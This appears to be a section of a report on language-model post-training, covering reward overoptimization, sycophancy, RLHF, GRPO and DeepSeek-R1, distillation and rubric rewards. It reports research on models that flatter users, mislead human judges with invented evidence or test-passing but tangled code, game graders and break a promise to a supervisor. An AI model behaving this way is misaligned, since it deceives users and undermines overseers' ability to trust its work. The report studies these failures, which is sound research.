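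DPO and its relatives show the same rise and fall, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted them well. When the KL constraint was weak, most models peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and the largest IPO model showed hardly any.

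The gold judge in the experiments is right by definition. But the people in OpenAI's A/B test liked the new GPT-4o, so even a perfect model of their approval would have rewarded it. Gao and colleagues call this gap between what people choose and what they want the main limitation of their work.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They tested them in four ways:

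- They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a math solution. The assistants gave warmer feedback when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.
- They answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They suggested a wrong answer while saying they were really not sure. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.
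- They credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they named the right poet when asked directly.

The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 preference pairs by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to choose more truthful answers.

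In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues had a model write a persuasive answer agreeing with each of 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored this answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, but they also did not hold the mistaken beliefs. A user who does hold one may well be more likely to give the sycophantic answer a thumbs-up.

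Approval can also diverge from accuracy when nobody's beliefs are at stake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run their own tests.

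For the questions, one reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. Another had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how the students checked code. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but the judges changed their minds:

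| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one choice and ended up defending the other. After RLHF, it made consistent arguments and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the students' tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not being lazy.

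When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. Reinforcement learning itself was therefore not the problem, although a program that checks answers can also have loopholes. The results come from small models and hurried judges, but much of the feedback that companies collect also comes from people who spend little time on each answer.

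### The pull toward long answers

Length is the easiest quality to overdo, and it had already accounted for part of RLHF's advantage in OpenAI's summarization work. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. In their three settings, this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They traced the bias toward length mainly to reward models, which learn even slight preferences for length in the data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 answers and the rewards given by a model trained on Anthropic's data.

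The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead trains the reward model so that its scores depend less on length, and reports better results than with a penalty. It is hard to know how much to correct for length, because people often do want more detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. A reward model that ignored length completely might be wrong too. Correcting for length also doesn't prevent over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, win rates still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply. Length is still among the persistent biases that *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines in reward models.

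### How much of the blame belongs to the method

Some researchers reply that sycophancy comes from developers' choices of data and targets, and not from preference tuning as such. The best evidence for this comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, who tested three small open models after each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion, or was too accommodating when it gave personal advice:

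| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
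| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Too accommodating in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT was in Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions, and it came from the final stage, RLVR. The models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference tuning. Sharma and colleagues had noticed that Claude 2, too, was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, though some forms of sycophancy then increased.

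However, other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already gone through preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sycophancy could have come from there. Using the internal representations of the three models they studied, they also found that the chosen answers in each model's preference data leaned further toward sycophancy than the rejected ones. So preference tuning was also pushing the models toward sycophancy, even if it had little left to add.

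How much preference data favors agreeable answers depends heavily on where the data comes from. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured how often the preferred answer in a pair was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Agreeing with the user is often right, so cases where the user is wrong are more informative. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

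AI feedback has the same weakness, since a policy can also exploit the wording of a grader's criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded answers that avoided correcting the user. A small Llama model trained on criteria that stressed these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for criteria that stressed the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

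The reply is right about where sycophancy comes from, and it fits the GPT-4o incident, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on earlier versions without this result. It is less convincing as a defense of the method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge's labels were perfectly consistent, yet optimization still amplified the proxy's errors. Even a slight preference for agreement may therefore grow into a serious fault under strong enough optimization.

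### What helps

The standard defense is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. A stronger penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty helps only when developers know roughly where quality peaks, and they need a better measure than the reward model to find that point.

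Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores. In this invented example, one of three reward models has not fallen for a flattering answer:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
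| Honest | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.19 |

The plain average still favors flattery, while the other two methods favor honesty. Ensembles need more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce the gaming of reward models but don't eliminate it. Ensembles are probably a weak defense against sycophancy in particular, because if the people who supplied the labels liked agreement, every reward model in the ensemble will have learned to reward it.

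Better judgments deal with that problem more directly. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation Claude 2's reward model was scoring, the answers it selected were consistently less sycophantic. To estimate how much room for improvement was left, they told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and picked the best. With the ordinary reward model, about 75% of the winning answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth but could choose only from the answers the model had written.

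Fresh comparisons should help as well, as they did in Anthropic's weekly retraining. If Gao and colleagues' formula applies anew in each round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. But new labels from the same people will repeat their mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting. They haven't yet trained a model on such data to measure the effect.

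### How sycophantic newer models are

A pre-release test for sycophancy has to assess whether a model's agreement with the user is deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one from 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing, with notes on whether the user's claim is sound. Their automatic grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

They ran it on 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which is from the newest generation. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This range suggests that developers can largely train sycophancy out, at least in the forms this test covers. The rates don't show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use, because the messages were written to provoke flattery. On average, the models gave in to 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement,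 and to 14% from users who seemed open to it.

OpenAI had suspected that memory could make sycophancy worse, and these tests support that. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI withdrew. A profile of a different person made little difference.

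## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for checkable answers

A reward model can learn to prefer flattery because its scores come from people's choices. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this on tasks where a program can check the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that learned to reason mainly through RLVR. DeepSeek still used preference reward models at the end of training to make R1 more helpful and safer. R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, but some models from late 2026 used more GPU-hours for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

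### What a program can check

In math, the prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box, so that a program can find it. A match with the known solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list the questions they used:

| Type of question | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | The final number, expression or equation |
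| Programming contests | 17,000 | Whether the code passes hidden tests |
| Bugs in real software | 8,000 | Whether the fixed code passes the tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | The chosen option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | The chosen option or number |

They left out mathematical proofs because it was difficult to determine whether a proof was correct.

These checks evaluate only the result. A model whose errors cancel out earns the same reward as one that reasons correctly, and blind guessing on a four-option question earns a reward a quarter of the time. Tests for code can also miss mistakes. For one set of contest problems, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then selected tests that caught known wrong solutions.

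Even so, a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a reward model. Guo and colleagues used no reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them during long training runs, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have required more computation and complicated the process.

OpenAI had already shown the promise of this approach with o1, a model from September 2024 that writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published few details of the method, but its charts show accuracy on a math contest rising with training compute (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, o1 improved most in areas where answers can be verified. The name RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 paper, which Ai2 published in November 2024.

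### How GRPO compares answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that its researchers had introduced in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to PPO. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a math problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. The figures change with the difficulty of the problem:

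| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on the model. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is then zero, so developers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) One reason to sample many answers is to get a mix of right and wrong ones. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question, so a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

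GRPO puts this advantage into PPO's clipped objective and subtracts a KL penalty:

maximize: min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL(policy, reference)

averaged over the group.

GRPO simplifies PPO mainly by removing the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy and so takes a lot of compute to train. The value model has to predict the remaining reward at each token, which is especially hard in long reasoning. The policy may later correct an early mistake, so it is hard to predict the final result from a half-finished answer. When a program also replaces the reward model, only two of PPO's four language models remain, the policy and the reference model.

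GRPO didn't produce much better results than a well-tuned PPO. Guo and colleagues compared the two on math problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting, which gives less weight to more distant tokens, but nearly caught up when they weighted all later tokens equally. GRPO's main advantages were therefore that it needs less compute and less tuning.

DeepSeek also changed how the KL penalty works. PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so longer answers tend to be penalized more. An average penalty of 0.0002 per token would add up to 2 over 10,000 tokens, twice the reward for a right answer. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective, so it doesn't discourage long reasoning in this way. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how quickly the model changed more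 than how far it could eventually move from its starting point.

DeepSeek also used a loose clip in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, setting ε to 10, where OpenAI had used 0.2 for InstructGPT. A token's probability could grow to 11 times its original value before the clip applied. The lower limit was −9, which had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. Guo and colleagues found that lower values of ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

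GRPO has since become the standard method in open-source work, according to SemiAnalysis, and most open-weight models train with some variant of it.

### R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit the strategies the model could find. They prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own tags. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the tags.

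Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high school math students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, another test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, and words such as "mistake", "however" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, then became frequent after about step 8,000. In one solution the model broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Part of the change came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, when both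 accuracy and length jumped.

R1-Zero also benefited from its base model's pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of math and code, including worked reasoning, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's results therefore don't settle whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what is already there.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant in ways that none of its rewards measured. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it followed formatting instructions poorly.

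### The stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages, starting again from the base model:

1. **Cold start.** The researchers sampled reasoning from R1-Zero and kept solutions that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. The base model then learned from a few thousand of these examples by supervised fine-tuning.
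2. **Reasoning training.** The model went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. To stop it from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because it made answers easier to read.
3. **Fine-tuning on filtered samples.** The researchers used the model from stage 2 to write many solutions and kept only correct ones, a form of rejection sampling. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions. They then fine-tuned the base model on the combined set.
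4. **Final reinforcement learning.** The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and kept the rules for checkable questions. In the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added general prompts and scored the answers with preference reward models.

DeepSeek added the cold-start stage partly to make R1 more appealing to users. People find reasoning in the first person more engaging, so DeepSeek taught R1 to write "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we". Guo and colleagues warned that this style might lead users to trust the model too much. They said it resulted from their own engineering and was not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

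They tested the model after every stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | Reasoning training | Filtered samples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
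| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The cold start's small set of examples improved the model's presentation and made it much better at following instructions, but its AIME score was almost 19 points below R1-Zero's. Reasoning training recovered most of the difference. The final R1 was about as good as R1-Zero at AIME problems and far better at nearly everything else in the table.

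DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples, and they reasoned better than the versions that Qwen's and Llama's developers had tuned. The R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential" and thought it might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

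### What preferences still did

The largest gains in the final stage were on chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 rose by 25 points and ArenaHard by 17, while AIME rose by less than 2. That stage combined rule-based and preference rewards, so the table can't show how much each contributed. But the earlier round of reasoning training had raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 6 points and lowered ArenaHard by 4, so most of the final stage's chat gains probably came from the preference rewards.

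Most of these preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's existing chat model, which judged each pair of answers four times with their order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also kept chosen and rejected answers about equally long across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favor length. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, and this one scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

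The judging instructions used ArenaHard's own format, which probably helped R1 on that test. But people seem to have liked R1 too. A week after its release, it tied for first place with o1 and a Gemini model in Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking. Safety improved less clearly. DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, unless an additional system screened its inputs and outputs.

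DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps because longer training with them led to over-optimization. In one trial, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. R1-Zero had trained with rule-based rewards for more than 10,000 steps. Guo and colleagues concluded that pure reinforcement learning could achieve much more on tasks with a reliable check, and that tasks such as writing remained an open problem.

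### From 5% of pretraining to more than all of it

R1's training was cheap compared with pretraining. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, the fine-tuning data 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000. At $2 per hour, that comes to $294,000, not counting the base model or earlier experiments. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares it with two recent open-weight models, Beam from Reflection AI and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab:

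| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

The last ratio is an estimate, because Thinking Machines gave the length of the pretraining run but not the number of GPUs. It is high partly because that run lasted less than three days. Inkling 2 Small used about three times as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as R1, and Beam about 50 times as many. Lambert adds that GPUs spend much of a reinforcement learning run generating answers, which doesn't use them as fully, so reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

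The same shift has happened at the largest companies. Lambert cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%.

Much of this compute goes into longer tasks. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a math or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking the results took too long. Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts for Beam over four weeks on 10,500 GPUs.

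Reflection also wanted Beam to use fewer tokens, so it added a penalty for unnecessary ones. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, said that a model trained naively in this way "will just learn to not solve the task" (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Suppose, for illustration, that solving a task earns 1, and an attempt uses 30,000 tokens at a penalty of 0.01 per thousand. If the model has a 10% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 on average, so giving up at once is better. If it has a 60% chance, an attempt is worth +0.3. Antonoglou said that with enough reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve the task using few tokens.

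### Training specialists and then combining them

R1 learned all its reasoning subjects together. As developers added software engineering, web search and other agent tasks, the subjects began to interfere with one another. Training on them one after another can make the model lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Xiaomi introduced with its MiMo-V2-Flash model, avoids both problems by training a separate specialist model for each subject and then combining their skills in one model.

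The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a base model on millions of general examples. It then trained copies of the result separately with reinforcement learning, to make specialists in areas such as math, coding, search and safety. Finally, a student model, which also started from the fine-tuned model, learned from all of them. For each prompt, the student writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The student's loss is

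loss = average over the student's tokens of log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Over many samples, this is the KL divergence from student to teacher. RLHF uses the same measure to hold a policy close to its reference model, whereas here it pulls the student toward a better one. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the student writes three tokens with these probabilities:

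| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |

The update makes the second token more likely and the third much less likely. With GRPO, all three would share one advantage based on the final answer, so it would take many attempts to isolate the mistaken token. The student also trains on its own answers, so it learns how the teacher would respond to errors the student actually makes. By default, Xiaomi added the ordinary advantage from checking the final answer, weighted by α, so the student can do better than its teacher.

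Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared the method with the alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using specialists in math, following instructions and software engineering. A score of 0 means no improvement over the fine-tuned model, and 1 means the student matches each specialist in its own subject:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 0.88 |
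| Combining the specialists' parameter changes | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |

MOPD also needed fewer samples. In instruction following and software engineering, it approached the specialists' level after 25,000 to 30,000 samples, while training on all subjects together took 150,000 to 180,000 in each. However, these counts don't include the samples needed to train the specialists.

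In MiMo-V2-Flash itself, which has 309 billion parameters, the student matched or beat the best teacher on most tests. On the 2025 AIME, its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the math specialist's 93.9%. The losses were larger in areas that Ma and colleagues left out of their own table. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the student trailed its teacher by 6.3 points on a web search test and by 3.9 points on creative writing, where the best available teacher was an unchanged copy of the student.

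Other developers quickly took up the idea. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek V4 was trained with more than ten teachers and compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. This measures the KL divergence more precisely than using only the token the student generated. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that uses fewer resources by keeping the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and grouping the rest together. This method also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so that the student is penalized most for giving a low probability to a token that has a high probability under the teacher. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 uses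 a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers to keep the model from drifting on some prompts.

The on-policy part may not be necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which well-tuned distillation on fixed answers matched MOPD, and merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. In its own experiments with models that handle both images and text, merging closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation. Ma and colleagues' comparison may therefore understate how well the simpler methods can work when carefully tuned.

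### Do models learn to satisfy the checker?

Flattery doesn't raise the score when a program checks the answers, but a model can still learn the wrong goal. Developers want the model to solve the user's problem. A model that instead tries to work out and do what the grader rewards would earn the same reward as long as the two goals coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a model that had to generate a random odd number answered 4 when a stray piece of text said that a grader rewarded even numbers.

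The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, wanted a measure that didn't depend on the model mentioning the grader. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in Python) while the user prefers ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

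grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the copies used comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that always followed the user would have a negative gap. Since the grader's and the user's preferences are opposite, a large positive gap can't come from a model that assumes they agree. The researchers repeated the test, replacing the user with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU regulation.

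They ran it on several checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, only for capability. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on. When the test pitted the other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed fairly close to zero. So the training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

The effect extended beyond coding style to honesty. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task. The early checkpoint's honesty depended on this much less.

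To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and in short programming tasks the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. These results are good evidence that the measure works as intended, but large gaps in models given invented documents don't show how often those models would mislead a user in practice.

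One reply is that the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so they may be weak evidence about released models. Schoen, one of the study's researchers, had answered a similar point in an earlier online discussion. He attributed the better behavior of released Claude models to their safety training, and expected that an earlier Claude checkpoint that had learned to exploit its rewards would behave like OpenAI's. On this view, later training has to correct a problem that capability training creates.

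OpenAI researchers supplemented ordinary reinforcement learning with a small share of conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness about its reasoning. The Decoder reports that the resulting model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. OpenAI describes this as broad generalization from a limited set of traits.

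The result shows that reinforcement learning can improve behavior well outside the situations used in training. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reward-seeking model would also do well on a test if it believed the grader wanted honesty. Running the grader-gap test before and after this training would be more informative, since a model that had learned to value honesty for its own sake should stay honest even after reading that graders reward dishonesty.

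## Rubrics for answers that cannot be checked

DeepSeek could let a program reward R1's math because every problem had a known answer, but most requests don't have one. Kimi cites writing research reports as a typical example in its announcement of the Kimi K2 model. An ordinary reward model can score a report, but the single number doesn't show whether the report scored well for its accuracy or its length. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. A language model grades each answer against the rubric, and the grade becomes the reward. People can read and correct a rubric, but the policy can still learn to exploit the model that applies it.

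### Writing a rubric from a reference answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions at Scale AI. They gave a language model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. It usually wrote close to the minimum, with an average of 7.5. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a grader could check it without expert knowledge. There were four categories:

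- **Essential:** facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid.
- **Important:** key reasoning, completeness or clarity.
- **Optional:** helpful extras.
- **Pitfall:** common mistakes, worded so that avoiding the mistake earns credit.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies a simplified version of the question's rubric to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

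| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
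| Interprets the patient's acid level | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Answer A earns 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, and answer B earns 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. The dangerous answer, A, scores higher because failing an essential criterion loses it only some points, and its neat calculation earns enough to offset them.

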